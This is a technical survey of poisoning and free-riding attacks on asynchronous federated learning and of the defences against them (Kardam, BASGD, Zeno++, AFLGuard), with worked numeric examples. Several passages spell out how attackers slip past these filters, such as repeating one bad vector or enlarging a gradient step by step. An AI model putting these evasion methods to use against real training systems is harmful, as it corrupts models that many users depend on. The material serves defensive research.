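# Model Poisoning and Unfair Compensation in Asynchronous Federated Learning: Threats and Known Defences

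## How asynchronous federated learning works and how participants can cheat

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. The participants, which may be phones, hospitals or companies, each train a copy of the model on their own records and send a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new version and sends it back to the participants. Google uses this method to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, Apple to personalise Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank to rate the credit of small firms, according to *SoK*, a benchmark study of attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

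This arrangement protects participants' data but also hides their training from the server. An update is a long list of numbers that doesn't prove it came from honest training. A participant can therefore send numbers that damage the model, or collect the finished model (or a payment for helping to build it) without training anything. Both kinds of cheating are harder to police in asynchronous federated learning, where the server does not wait for every participant, so updates arrive at irregular times and are computed from old versions of the model.

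### One synchronous round

Ordinary federated learning runs in rounds. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) calls FedAvg the most widely employed algorithm. In FedAvg, the server picks a group of participants and sends them all the same version of the model. Each participant computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error on that participant's data rises fastest, and moves its copy a little the other way. It repeats this several times and sends back the result. The server waits until every chosen participant has reported, then averages the results, weighting each by the participant's share of the data. The next round starts from this new version.

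Waiting for slow participants lengthens training. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with 100 participants and found that training took twice as long when the standard deviation of their computing speeds was twelve times as large. Adding participants brings only a limited benefit. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, found that a tenfold increase, from 100 participants per round to 1,000, cut the number of rounds by less than half. A server can invite 30 percent more participants than it needs and ignore the slowest, but this wastes the slow participants' work, and the model learns less from the kinds of people who own slow phones.

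### The asynchronous rule and its discount for lateness

Asynchronous training drops the wait. The server changes the model as soon as any one participant reports, by a rule that Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, write in one line:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t−τ)

Here w(t) is version t of the model, η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and g(t−τ) is the update the participant computed from version t−τ. The staleness, τ, is the number of versions the model has advanced since the one the participant trained from. After the step, the server sends the new version only to the participant that sent the update, and the others continue with the versions they have.

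An old update points downhill from a place the model has left, so most systems shrink it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, proposed the algorithm FedAsync, which later work keeps as a baseline. Its participants send back a whole trained model, and the server mixes that into its own:

new model = (1 − α·s(τ)) × old model + α·s(τ) × participant's model

The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1, and s(τ) is the staleness discount. Xie and colleagues tried three:

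- constant: s(τ) = 1, so no discount at all;
- polynomial: s(τ) = (τ + 1)^(−a);
- hinge: s(τ) = 1 up to a tolerated staleness b, and 1 / (a(τ − b) + 1) beyond it.

On the image set CIFAR-10, with 100 devices and staleness of up to 16, the polynomial and hinge discounts gave similar accuracy, and both trained more stably than the constant. But with that experiment's settings (a = 0.5 for the polynomial, a = 10 and b = 4 for the hinge), an update 15 versions old keeps a quarter of its weight under the polynomial and less than one percent under the hinge, so the choice between them decides whether a late participant has any real influence on the model. The experiment could not show this difference in influence because it drew each update's staleness at random, with no device systematically later than another. The proof that FedAsync converges also assumes a ceiling on staleness, which a participant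 who returns after a week offline may well exceed.

### Buffers, and the word "semi-asynchronous"

FedBuff, a method from Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, is a compromise between waiting for every participant and waiting for none. Participants train and report whenever they like, and the server stores their updates in a buffer. Once K updates have arrived, the server averages them and changes the model in one step. It discounts each update by a factor of 1/√(1 + τ). K = 10 worked well on every task they tried. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) points out that strictly asynchronous training is the same method with a buffer of one.

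Nguyen and colleagues counted the round trips between participants and server needed for the model to reach a set accuracy. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, FedBuff needed about 32,000 trips, FedAsync 37,000 and the best synchronous method 104,000. Synchronous methods needed up to 3.3 times as many trips as FedBuff. FedAsync needed 2.5 times as many as FedBuff on a collection of tweets, but only slightly more on the two image sets. Increasing the buffer size from K = 10 to K = 100 more than doubled the number of trips FedBuff needed on CelebA.

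Buffering also reduces staleness, because the server updates the model less often. If the maximum staleness without a buffer is τ, then with a buffer of K updates it is at most τ/K, rounded up.

Gao and colleagues call this approach semi-asynchronous because updates may be old but the server handles them in batches. Others use "asynchronous" more loosely. *AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies it to a server that waits for 40 of 100 participants. The distinction matters a great deal for defence.

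Meta also wanted the buffer to be compatible with secure aggregation, a family of techniques that show the server only the sum of many updates, so that it cannot infer anyone's data from a single one. This makes defence harder, because the server cannot pick out a bad update from the sum, at least without further cryptography.

### Dropping out and coming back

Participants drop out because the network fails, the battery runs low or the device breaks down. Suppose A, B and C all receive version 0 of the model, and C loses its connection before it can report.

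| Step | Who reports | Trained from | Model moves | Staleness | Weight 1/√(1+τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | version 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | B | version 0 | 1 → 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 to 8 | A and B in turn, C offline | the version before the current one | 2 → 8 | 1 each time | 0.71 |
| 9 | C, back online | version 0 | 8 → 9 | 8 | 0.33 |

C did as much work on its one update as the others did on each of theirs, but that update is one of nine and carries only about 5 percent of the total weight. Under the hinge discount above, it would have kept a fortieth of its weight instead of a third. With a buffer of four, the model would have moved only two versions in the meantime, and C's update would have kept 58 percent of its weight.

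The discount is useful because an old update can harm the model even when the participant who sent it is honest. Suppose a model has a single parameter whose best value is 10, and an honest update is the current value minus 10, give or take a little for differences in data. At version 0 the parameter is 0, so C honestly computes −10. By version 8 the parameter has reached 9, where a fresh update would be about −1. With a learning rate of 0.25, C's old update at full weight moves the parameter from 9 to 11.5, which is further from the target. At a third of its weight, the same update moves the parameter to about 9.8, which is closer.

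Training aims to produce a model that fits all participants' data on average, but when some participants drop out, the server in effect fits the average of those who remain. This changes the training target if the data are non-IID, meaning that they differ in kind from one participant to the next. *FedDGIC* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues) tries to correct for this by grouping participants with similar models and letting the rest of the group stand in for a missing member. The server counts a participant as dropped once it falls a set number of versions behind its group. If one of three members drops out, the server gives each report from the other two enough extra weight to keep the group's influence on the model unchanged. When a participant returns, the server discounts its old update, sends it the current model and counts it as present again. The scheme assumes that the remaining members are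 honest, and a malicious one gains weight each time another member of its group drops out.

### Why robust averages need a batch

Plain averaging has no defence against a single bad participant. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, one participant who knows the others' updates can set the result to any value. It sends the desired total minus the others' weighted updates, divided by its own weight. Blanchard and colleagues call such a participant Byzantine, the usual term in distributed computing for one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.

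The standard defence is robust aggregation, which combines participants' updates using a formula that limits the influence of a minority. Three such rules recur in this field. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two of them, the median and the trimmed mean, which treat each model parameter separately. The median takes the middle value of all the updates for that parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest.

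Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead. Suppose n participants report and at most f are Byzantine. The server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and adopts the update with the lowest score. If the score counted distances to all the other updates, two colluders could defeat it. One would send an enormous update to move the mean far from the honest updates, and the other would send an update equal to the new mean. Krum's guarantee requires that 2f + 2 < n and that honest updates agree fairly closely with one another. A variant, MultiKrum, averages several low-scoring updates and usually performs better. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

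Now go back to the one-parameter model, standing at 9. Four honest participants send −1, −1.1, −0.9 and −1, and an attacker sends +50.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2 |
| Median | −1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | −0.97 |
| Krum, with f = 1 | −1 |

Taking the mean would move the parameter far in the wrong direction. The attacker has little effect on the results of the other rules. Under Krum, one of the −1 updates scores 0.01 and the +50 update scores more than 5,000.

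When the server applies each update on arrival, the +50 arrives alone and these defences fail. The median of one number is that number, there is nothing to trim, and Krum needs at least five updates to tolerate one attacker. The server cannot tell from this update alone that +50 is absurd and −1 is normal, so it applies the update, and at a learning rate of 0.25 the parameter drops from 9 to −3.5.

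A buffer restores limited protection. Ten updates satisfy Krum's condition only if at most three come from attackers, and fast participants can fill more than their share of the buffer. The theory behind the trimmed mean also fits a buffer poorly, because Yin and colleagues assume that all participants draw their data from the same distribution and compute their gradients at the same version of the model. Under these assumptions, the trimmed mean does as well as any method can on well-behaved problems, with an error of roughly α/√n + 1/√(nm), where α is the Byzantine share, m the number of participants and n the number of data points each one holds. A buffer of updates from five versions of the model, computed on five kinds of data, breaks both assumptions.

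### What attackers control and know

Nearly all the work in this field assumes that the server is honest and that the attacker controls some of the participants, either by breaking into real ones or by signing up fake ones. The attacker can tamper with their training data (data poisoning) or with the updates they send (model poisoning). Experiments most often make about a fifth of the participants malicious. Gao and colleagues use 10 of 50 in most of their tests, and Kang and Li use 20 of 100.

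Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows, and their results are hard to compare without checking this assumption. An attacker with full knowledge sees every participant's update and knows the server's defence. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the updates of the participants it controls, though Gao and colleagues assume that even this attacker knows the defence. They test against an attacker with full knowledge, reasoning that a defence that withstands it should also withstand attackers who know less. Kang and Li assume a less informed attacker, which has the data and updates of the participants it controls, as well as the loss function and the learning rate.

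Asynchrony also lets participants exploit timing. Cox and colleagues assume that attackers know exactly when everyone else will report and can send an update just before or just after any honest one. This assumption favours the attacker, since real participants rarely announce their schedules, though an attacker with many devices could perhaps learn a good deal by watching how fast the version number rises.

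### The standard attacks

Model poisoning has two aims. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy in general. A backdoor leaves a hidden rule in the model that produces a chosen error when a trigger is present, such as a traffic-sign reader that takes a stop sign with a certain sticker for a speed limit. The same handful of attacks turns up in experiment after experiment:

| Attack | What the malicious participant does | What it needs to know |
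|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Trains normally on wrong labels, for example swapping class 0 with class 9 | Its own data |
| Sign flipping | Reverses its honest update, sometimes enlarged | Its own update |
| Gaussian noise | Sends random numbers in place of an update | Nothing |
| LIE ("a little is enough") | Sends the average honest update, shifted slightly in every parameter | The mean and spread of honest updates, or an estimate |
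| Min-Max | Shifts the average as far as it can while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other | Honest updates, or an estimate |
| Min-Sum | Does the same with a limit on the sum of squared distances to the honest updates | Honest updates, or an estimate |
| Gradient deviation | Chooses its update so that the combined step goes against the true gradient | The true direction, or an estimate |
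| Backdoor | Trains on examples that carry a trigger and a false label, often enlarging the update | Its own data |

The same name can refer to different attacks. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, "Gaussian" means pure noise with a standard deviation of 200, which is conspicuous. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) distinguishes pure noise from a subtler attack, in which the attacker adds noise to an honest update.

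*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do real damage with small changes, whereas earlier defences assumed that it takes large ones, which stand out. Its attack, LIE, moves a value as far from the mean as possible while still letting it end up as the median. If 24 of 50 participants are malicious, two honest participants' values must lie further out than theirs, and the normal distribution puts the limit at 1.75 standard deviations. In the one-parameter example, such an attacker would send a value close to −0.9, just like an honest participant. A change that small does no harm to a single parameter. The harm comes from shifting very many parameters at once, round after round, while the honest deviations largely cancel out. With a fifth of the participants malicious, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50 percent, and Krum, the trimmed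 mean and a combination of the two all failed to stop it. The attacker did not need to see honest updates because its own participants' data gave a good enough estimate, but that estimate relies on all participants having similar data.

The same year, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) made the first systematic study of attacks tailored to robust aggregation rules. It adapted two defences against data poisoning to counter these attacks. One of them worked in some cases, but in others neither was enough. Robust aggregation therefore had some weaknesses even when the server had a batch of updates to compare, which asynchronous learning takes away. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses label flipping, LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum as representative attacks in its tests.

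The damage these attacks do to an asynchronous system with no defence depends heavily on the task. Gao and colleagues ran plain asynchronous training on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the participants malicious and staleness of up to ten versions. The test error, meaning the share of test images the model got wrong, was 22 percent without an attack, 37 percent with label flipping, 48 percent with sign flipping, 80 percent with Gaussian noise and 84 percent with Min-Max. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 90 percent. A backdoor with enlarged updates worked on every targeted image, but it also raised the test error to 85 percent, which an operator would easily notice. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, label flipping had no measurable effect. In Kang and Li's tests of undefended FedBuff, LIE lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on handwritten digits and by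 30 points on CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10.

### Damaged models and misdirected rewards

Cheating can damage the model, which harms everyone who uses it. It can also send a reward to the wrong participant, even if the model is undamaged.

Participants may be rewarded with money or simply with the model. Under the asynchronous rule above, the server answers every report with the newest version of the model, so anyone who sends a report gets a current copy, whatever the report contains. Free-riders take the model or the payment without training on data, and they have good reason to leave the model intact because they want to use it or be paid for it. If one of five participants sends zeros while the others send roughly −1, the average is roughly −0.8 instead of −1, and training slows by about a fifth. A check designed to catch a report of +50 will not detect this.

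Compensation can therefore be unfair, meaning out of line with real contribution, in two ways. Cheats can get too much by faking work or inflating the score that the server uses to measure it, and honest participants with slow or broken connections can get too little. Participant C shows how easily this underpayment can happen even when nobody cheats. Payment by number of updates gives C a ninth of the money, and payment by discounted weight gives it a twentieth. Neither method accounts for the value of C's data. If C was the only participant with recordings of a rare dialect, for example, its data may have been worth more than everything A sent after its first report.

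Reducing one kind of unfair compensation can worsen the other. If a server pays only for updates that pass its checks, making the checks stricter can stop free-riders from being paid, but it also tends to deny payment to honest participants whose updates arrive late.

### An honest late update can look like an attack

If C's update replaces the attacker's in the earlier batch, the server holds −1, −1.1, −0.9, −1 and −10. The median is −1, Krum picks −1, and the trimmed mean cuts off the −10, so all three rules treat C exactly as they treated the attacker. C's update points in the right direction but is ten times too long, because C computed it when the model had ten times as far to go.

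Kang and Li trained a digit classifier with 500 participants and plotted the updates that reached the server. The updates formed clusters by staleness, while differences in data spread them out within each cluster. Even when all participants had the same kind of data, updates from different versions of the model differed more from each other than poisoned updates differed from genuine ones. A detector that looks for outliers will therefore flag late updates before poisoned ones. Kang and Li also ran FLDetector, a detection method designed for synchronous training, on a semi-asynchronous system with no attackers, and accuracy fell by two to four percentage points on all four datasets.

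Non-IID data make cheating harder to detect. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that attackers can exploit skewed updates, since an unusual update may only reflect unusual data. A participant who is often offline may well have unusual data too. For example, a clinic with a poor connection sees different patients from a city hospital.

Some definitions of Byzantine failure include accidental faults as well as attacks. Blanchard and colleagues count stalled processes and skewed data among its practical causes, and Yin and colleagues add unreliable communication channels. This was reasonable for machines in a data centre, where a stalled computer is a fault to work around, but in federated learning it puts a hospital with a bad connection in the same category as an attacker. Under Krum's model, only a Byzantine participant can miss a round, and the server replaces the missing update with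 a zero.

Tolerating late updates is risky because participants can easily fake lateness. In FedAsync, each participant returns the version number along with its trained model, so it can misreport that number. The server could keep its own record of which version it sent to whom, but this gives little protection because an attacker can accept a version and deliberately delay its update. The update is then really late, and the server may attribute anything unusual in it to the delay.

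## Judging one update at a time, or in buffers: Kardam and BASGD

A server that takes updates one at a time can compare each one only with what it received earlier. Kardam, the first defence for asynchronous training, makes this comparison. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a random sample of the data. BASGD, which followed in 2020 and 2021, sorts participants into groups so that the server can take a median across the groups. Neither defence needs the server to hold any data of its own.

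### Kardam's ratio test

If the model's error changes smoothly, its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that the gradient never changes by more than a constant K times the distance the model has moved. A late honest gradient also stays within this limit, as long as the server compares it with the right version of the model.

The server does not know K, so Kardam estimates it from two ratios. The own-history ratio describes one participant:

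own-history ratio = ‖new gradient − its previous gradient‖ / ‖model it trained from now − model it trained from before‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The last-step ratio describes an arriving gradient:

last-step ratio = ‖arriving gradient − last gradient applied‖ / ‖current model − model one step earlier‖

The server accepts the gradient if its last-step ratio is no higher than a cutoff. With n participants, of whom at most f are Byzantine, the cutoff is the (n − f)/n quantile of all participants' own-history ratios. For ten participants and f = 3, that is the 70th percentile. Three attackers cannot move this cutoff outside the range of the honest ratios, however extreme their own are.

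Later work often simplifies the test by comparing a participant's own-history ratio directly with the cutoff, as Gao and colleagues do in their defence. The one-parameter model illustrates why the choice of ratio matters. In that model, an honest gradient changes by as much as the parameter does, so every honest ratio is 1, apart from noise. Suppose the cutoff is 1.2 and a fresh gradient of −1.33 has just moved the parameter from 8.67 to 9.

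| Arriving gradient | Own-history ratio | Last-step ratio |
|---|---|---|
| C last reported −10, from parameter 0. It reconnects, downloads the current model and sends −1 | 9 / 9 = 1, passes | 0.33 / 0.33 = 1, passes |
| C last reported −10, from parameter 0. It then computed −7.5 from parameter 2.5, lost its connection and delivers the −7.5 only now | 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, passes | 6.17 / 0.33 = 18.5, fails |
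| An attacker sends the same +50 as last time | 0, passes | 51.33 / 0.33 = 154, fails |

C's own-history ratio is low because, although its gradient has changed a great deal since its last report, so has the model, and the two changes cancel. But an attacker who keeps repeating one bad vector gets the lowest ratio possible, and passes every time because the test has only an upper limit. The last-step ratio rejects the +50 but also rejects C's late work. Damaskinos and colleagues concede that their filter will reject slow participants who are still in a steeply curved region when everyone else has moved on to a flatter one, and fast participants who reach a curved region early.

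Even a rejected +50 does some damage, because the attacker's own-history ratio of zero still counts towards the cutoff. If three of ten participants have ratios of zero, the 70th percentile falls to the middle of the seven honest ratios, and the server rejects three honest participants along with the attackers. This matches the worst case in the paper's analysis of the slowdown, where only n − 2f of the n − f honest participants remain useful, here four of seven. Even with no attackers, the server rejects the f/n of updates with the highest ratios, here 30 percent.

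The last-step ratio has no lower limit either, so a gradient passes if it resembles the one before it. In the example, each accepted gradient may be up to 30 percent larger than the last, because the cutoff of 1.2 times the learning rate of 0.25 is 0.3. An attacker who reports ten times in a row can therefore increase its gradient from −1.33 to about −18 without failing a check, and by then the parameter is near 27. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, a 2019 paper that reused the Lipschitz filter to check models sent by untrusted servers, found a related weakness: a well-crafted model could pass while being arbitrarily far from the correct ones. The paper therefore added a second filter that limits distance.

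### The frequency filter

To counter attackers who report many times in a row, Kardam limits how often it accepts updates from any one participant. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that if delays have no upper bound, a method that accepts any number of successive gradients from one participant cannot tolerate even one Byzantine participant, because the attacker only has to be faster than everyone else.

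The server lists the senders of the last 2f accepted gradients and the sender of the new one. If any f participants together account for more than f of these 2f + 1 entries, the server rejects the new gradient. At least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients therefore come from honest participants.

This rule is stricter than it looks. With f = 3, the list has seven entries, and no three participants may fill more than three of them. If anyone appeared twice, that participant and two others would fill four. All seven entries must therefore come from different participants, so a phone that trains ten times faster than the rest gets at most one acceptance in seven. The paper acknowledges that the filter can turn asynchronous training into a shuffled round-robin, and leaves open whether this is too harsh. A later survey, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*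 (2022), says the filter is too harsh.

The frequency filter can also halt training. If three of ten participants are attackers who stop reporting and one honest participant goes offline, the six who remain are all on the list already, so the server rejects whatever they send until a seventh participant gets a gradient accepted. The filter does not block C when it returns, because C has not been on the list for a long time, and the others may even be waiting for C so that training can resume.

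Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), who proposed the rival defence *Zeno++*, objected that this record-keeping relies on knowing who sent each gradient. A participant that can fake its identity evades both the check against its own history and the limit on how many updates it can contribute. A synchronous server can at least discard two reports under the same name in one round, but an asynchronous server expects repeated reports from the same participant.

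### Damping, proof and tests

Kardam also reduces the weight of gradients that pass both filters, according to their staleness τ. The discount can be any function that starts at 1 and falls steadily as τ grows. Damaskinos and colleagues tried 1/(1 + τ), e^(−0.5τ) and e^(−0.2τ) on CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, with an average staleness of 12. Training without a discount diverged. Training with e^(−0.5τ) was slow because that discount is steep and gave most updates almost no weight, and e^(−0.2τ) worked best. When they raised the staleness further, 1/(1 + τ) did better than e^(−0.2τ). For a participant 50 versions behind, 1/(1 + τ) leaves 2 percent of the weight and e^(−0.2τ) leaves less than a hundredth of one percent.

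So Kardam's server will probably reject old work from an honest participant, or scale it down to almost nothing. The participant faces no lasting penalty, because once it trains on the current model, its next gradient is as acceptable as anyone's.

Kardam's convergence proof places no upper limit on staleness, which is unusual. It requires n > 3f + 1, so attackers must make up less than a third of the participants. It also assumes that each honest gradient is correct on average for the whole training task, which holds if everyone draws data from the same source.

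The experiments used ten participants with f = 3, but the proof requires at least eleven. Most runs had no attackers and measured how much the defence hindered honest training. The server dropped 27.9 percent of honest gradients with the 1/(1 + τ) discount and 19.6 percent with e^(−0.2τ). In the one attack the paper reports, three participants reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten, and Kardam rejected every one of these gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues put little weight on this test because, they argued, nobody can try every attack, so only a proof can establish resilience.

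### BASGD: one median across several buffers

*BASGD* (Yang and Li, 2021), short for buffered asynchronous SGD, went back to comparing updates with each other. The server assigns each participant to one of B buffers and averages each arriving gradient into its sender's buffer. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server takes the median of the B averages for each parameter, uses the result to update the model, and empties the buffers.

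Take six participants and three buffers, with the parameter again at 9. Participant 2 is an attacker, and participant 6 has not reported yet.

| Buffer | Received | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants 1 and 4 | −1 and −1.1 | −1.05 |
| Participants 2 and 5 | +50 and −0.9 | 24.55 |
| Participants 3 and 6 | −1 | −1 |

The median is −1, and the parameter moves from 9 to 9.25, as it should. The attacker has spoiled only participant 5's work. Sending +50 a hundred times would not help the attacker, because all hundred copies would land in the same buffer, so BASGD does not need to limit successive updates. In FedBuff, anyone's updates can fill the single buffer, so those copies would dominate the average.

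If participant 3 also turns malicious and sends +50, the averages become −1.05, 24.55 and 50. The median is now 24.55, and the parameter drops to 2.9. Two attackers who share a buffer do no more harm than one, but they may fall into different buffers, so the server needs at least 2r + 1 buffers to be safe against r attackers.

The server waits longer when BASGD uses more buffers. BASGD is ordinary asynchronous training with one buffer, but if each participant has a buffer, the server waits for everyone, as in synchronous training. The last column below assumes that 30 participants report in random order, so some buffers receive several updates before the last one receives any.

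| Buffers | Participants per buffer | Attackers tolerated | Average number of reports before the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 15 | 2 | 7 | 50 |
| 30 | 1 | 14 | 120 |

The extra reports make the averages less noisy. But with 15 buffers, two participants who go offline together can leave a buffer empty and stop the training, and two attackers could do the same by sending nothing. Yang and Li therefore let the server reassign participants when everyone assigned to a buffer stops reporting.

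Unlike Kardam, BASGD accepts a returning participant's update without testing it. Suppose C is participant 4 and delivers its old −10 instead of the −1.1. The first buffer's average becomes −5.5, but the median of −5.5, 24.55 and −1 is still −1, so C's late update neither harms nor helps the step. It does weaken the protection against an attacker in another buffer. If the attacker had sent −50 instead of +50, the averages would be −5.5, −25.45 and −1, and the median would be −5.5, which carries the parameter past its target to 10.4. The attacker could not have done this without C's late update.

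The journal version, *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2023), introduces BASGDm, which adds momentum to BASGD. Its buffers collect running averages of each participant's gradients instead of single gradients. Averaging shrinks the random differences between honest participants but not a steady push in one direction, so small, persistent attacks such as LIE are harder to hide. The drawback is that a participant who reconnects can report mostly old gradients. If C keeps its running average through an outage, and each new gradient makes up a tenth of it, then nine tenths of C's first report after returning still comes from old gradients.

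### What later comparisons found

Yang and Li trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 30 participants. They used 10 buffers against three attackers and 15 against six, in each case enough to tolerate one more attacker. Under attack, BASGD produced a much better model than plain asynchronous training or Kardam did. They also found that Kardam rejected honest and malicious gradients at about the same rate, which slows training without protecting the model.

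Cox and colleagues tested both defences with 40 participants, ten of them malicious, on non-IID image data. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly after a fixed training time. A star marks a method whose runs broke down before that time.

| | No attack | Random noise | Reversed and multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST): FedAsync | 62.1 | 25.5 | 10.0 |
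| Handwritten digits: Kardam | 92.0 | 48.0* | 36.0* |
| Handwritten digits: BASGD | 66.9 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-10: FedAsync | 50.4 | 10.0* | 10.0* |
| CIFAR-10: Kardam | 64.8 | 10.0* | 10.1* |
| CIFAR-10: BASGD | 42.8 | 55.5 | 39.3 |

The last column shows the attack that Kardam blocked completely in its own paper. Here, the model trained with Kardam did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, and its results on digits varied widely from run to run. The difference in data may explain part of this, since Kardam's proof does not cover participants with different kinds of data. Both later papers promote a competing method, and Cox and colleagues rebuilt Kardam themselves, so some of the gap may come from the implementation. Still, two groups independently found that the filter does not separate attackers from honest participants.

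BASGD's odd improvement under random noise probably comes from its settings. Cox and colleagues used 2f + 1 buffers for f attackers, so BASGD had 21 buffers with ten attackers but only one with none. With one buffer, BASGD is plain asynchronous training, and its score without attackers is indeed close to FedAsync's.

The ranking reversed for backdoor attacks, with Kardam doing better than BASGD. On the digits, the hidden trigger worked 98.5 percent of the time against FedAsync, 34.4 percent against BASGD and 12.7 percent against Kardam. With 60 participants and reversed gradients, Kardam matched BASGD at first but got worse quickly as the share of attackers grew, while BASGD held up until attackers made up nearly 45 percent of participants.

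Both methods fail against subtler attacks. In the 2026 comparison by Gao and colleagues, the Min-Max attack pushed the error on CIFAR-10 to 82 percent with Kardam and 88 percent with BASGD, no better than with no defence. Dahan and Levy (2025) also point out in *Weight for Robustness* that neither method has a theoretical guarantee that its error will shrink towards zero as honest participants contribute more data, even when nobody attacks.

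## Checking updates against the server's own data: Zeno++, AFLGuard and Sageflow

A server that has a few training examples of its own can judge an update that arrives alone. It computes a reference update from those examples and compares the participant's update with it. In the one-parameter model, when the parameter is at 9, the reference would be close to −1, so an arriving update of +50 is plainly wrong. The server's operator collects and checks the examples, which are called a trusted dataset, so attackers cannot tamper with them however many participants they control.

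Zeno++, AFLGuard and Sageflow all check updates against the server's own data, but they compare different things, so they differ in how they treat honest participants whose updates arrive late or whose data is unusual.

### Zeno++: checking the direction

Zeno++, which Xie and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2020, accepts an update if it seems likely to lower the model's error on the trusted dataset. The direct way to find out is to apply each update and measure the error again, but this takes too much computing. Zeno++ estimates the answer from the reference gradient v in three steps:

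1. The server stretches or shrinks the arriving gradient to the length of v. Call the result g.
2. It computes a score, η⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖². The inner product ⟨v, g⟩ is large when the two gradients point the same way, η is the learning rate, and ρ sets a small penalty.
3. It applies g if the score is at least −ηε, where ε is a tolerance.

Since g and v have the same length, the test reduces to whether the cosine of the angle between them is at least ρ/η − ε/‖v‖². With the settings in the paper's experiments (η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1) and a reference v of length 1, the minimum cosine is −0.08, which allows an angle of up to about 95 degrees. The test gets looser as v gets shorter. When v has length 0.3, even an exactly reversed gradient passes, though the rescaling has also made that gradient short.

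Rescaling helps participant C. Zeno++ shrinks its late update from −10 to −1, and the parameter moves from 9 to 9.25, just as it would with a fresh update. Zeno++ does not discount updates for staleness, and the server rejects a stale update only if its direction no longer suits the current model.

Xie and colleagues proved a bound for problems in which a small gradient means that the model is nearly as good as it can be. After T accepted updates,

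excess error ≤ (1 − α√η)^T × initial excess error + (√η/α) × O(k²G + V + ε)

Here α is a constant tied to ρ, k is the reference's maximum age in versions, G is an upper limit on the squared length of the gradients, and V is an upper limit on the mean squared gap between the server's gradient and the true one. A mismatched trusted dataset makes V larger. The bound assumes no limit on participants' staleness or on the number of attackers. But T counts only accepted updates, so an operator can't use the bound to predict how much honest work the server will discard.

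Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10, giving the server 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and dividing the rest at random among ten participants. Four or eight of the participants reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten. With four attackers, Zeno++ trained slightly more slowly than an undefended system that nobody attacked. With eight, it was slower still but made progress, while plain asynchronous training and Kardam failed. Training on the server's images alone worked badly, so the participants did contribute something. However, Zeno++ rejected about half of all honest gradients, which is a lot under conditions made easy by drawing everyone's images from the same collection.

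### AFLGuard: checking the distance

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, compare length as well as direction. Their server accepts an update g if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

where v is again the reference. In two dimensions, with v = (1, 0), the server accepts everything inside a circle of radius λ around that point.

| Update | Distance from (1, 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
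| (1.2, 0.3), honest, ordinary data | 0.36 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| (0.5, 0.9), honest, unusual data | 1.03 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| (3, 0), honest but late | 2 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| (0, 0), from a free-rider | 1 | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| (−0.4, 0), from an attacker | 1.4 | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| (−1, 0), from an attacker | 2 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

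At λ = 1 the circle of accepted updates touches the origin, so no backward update can pass. At λ = 1.5 it extends to −0.5 times the reference, so an attacker can undo up to half a step with each report. If honest updates all equal the reference, attackers who send one report in five can then slow training by 30 percent, and they need two thirds of the reports to stop training. AFLGuard has no counterpart to Kardam's frequency filter, so a few fast devices could supply a large share of the reports.

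A small λ closes that gap but makes the server reject more updates from participants with unusual data. In the earlier one-parameter example, the trusted dataset puts the best value at 10. If a clinic's own data put it at 14, the clinic's update always differs from the reference by 4, while the reference shrinks as the parameter approaches 10. With λ = 1.5, the server accepts the clinic's updates until the parameter reaches 7.3. With λ = 0.5, it stops accepting them at 2, and from then on the clinic has no influence on the model, even if it reports on time.

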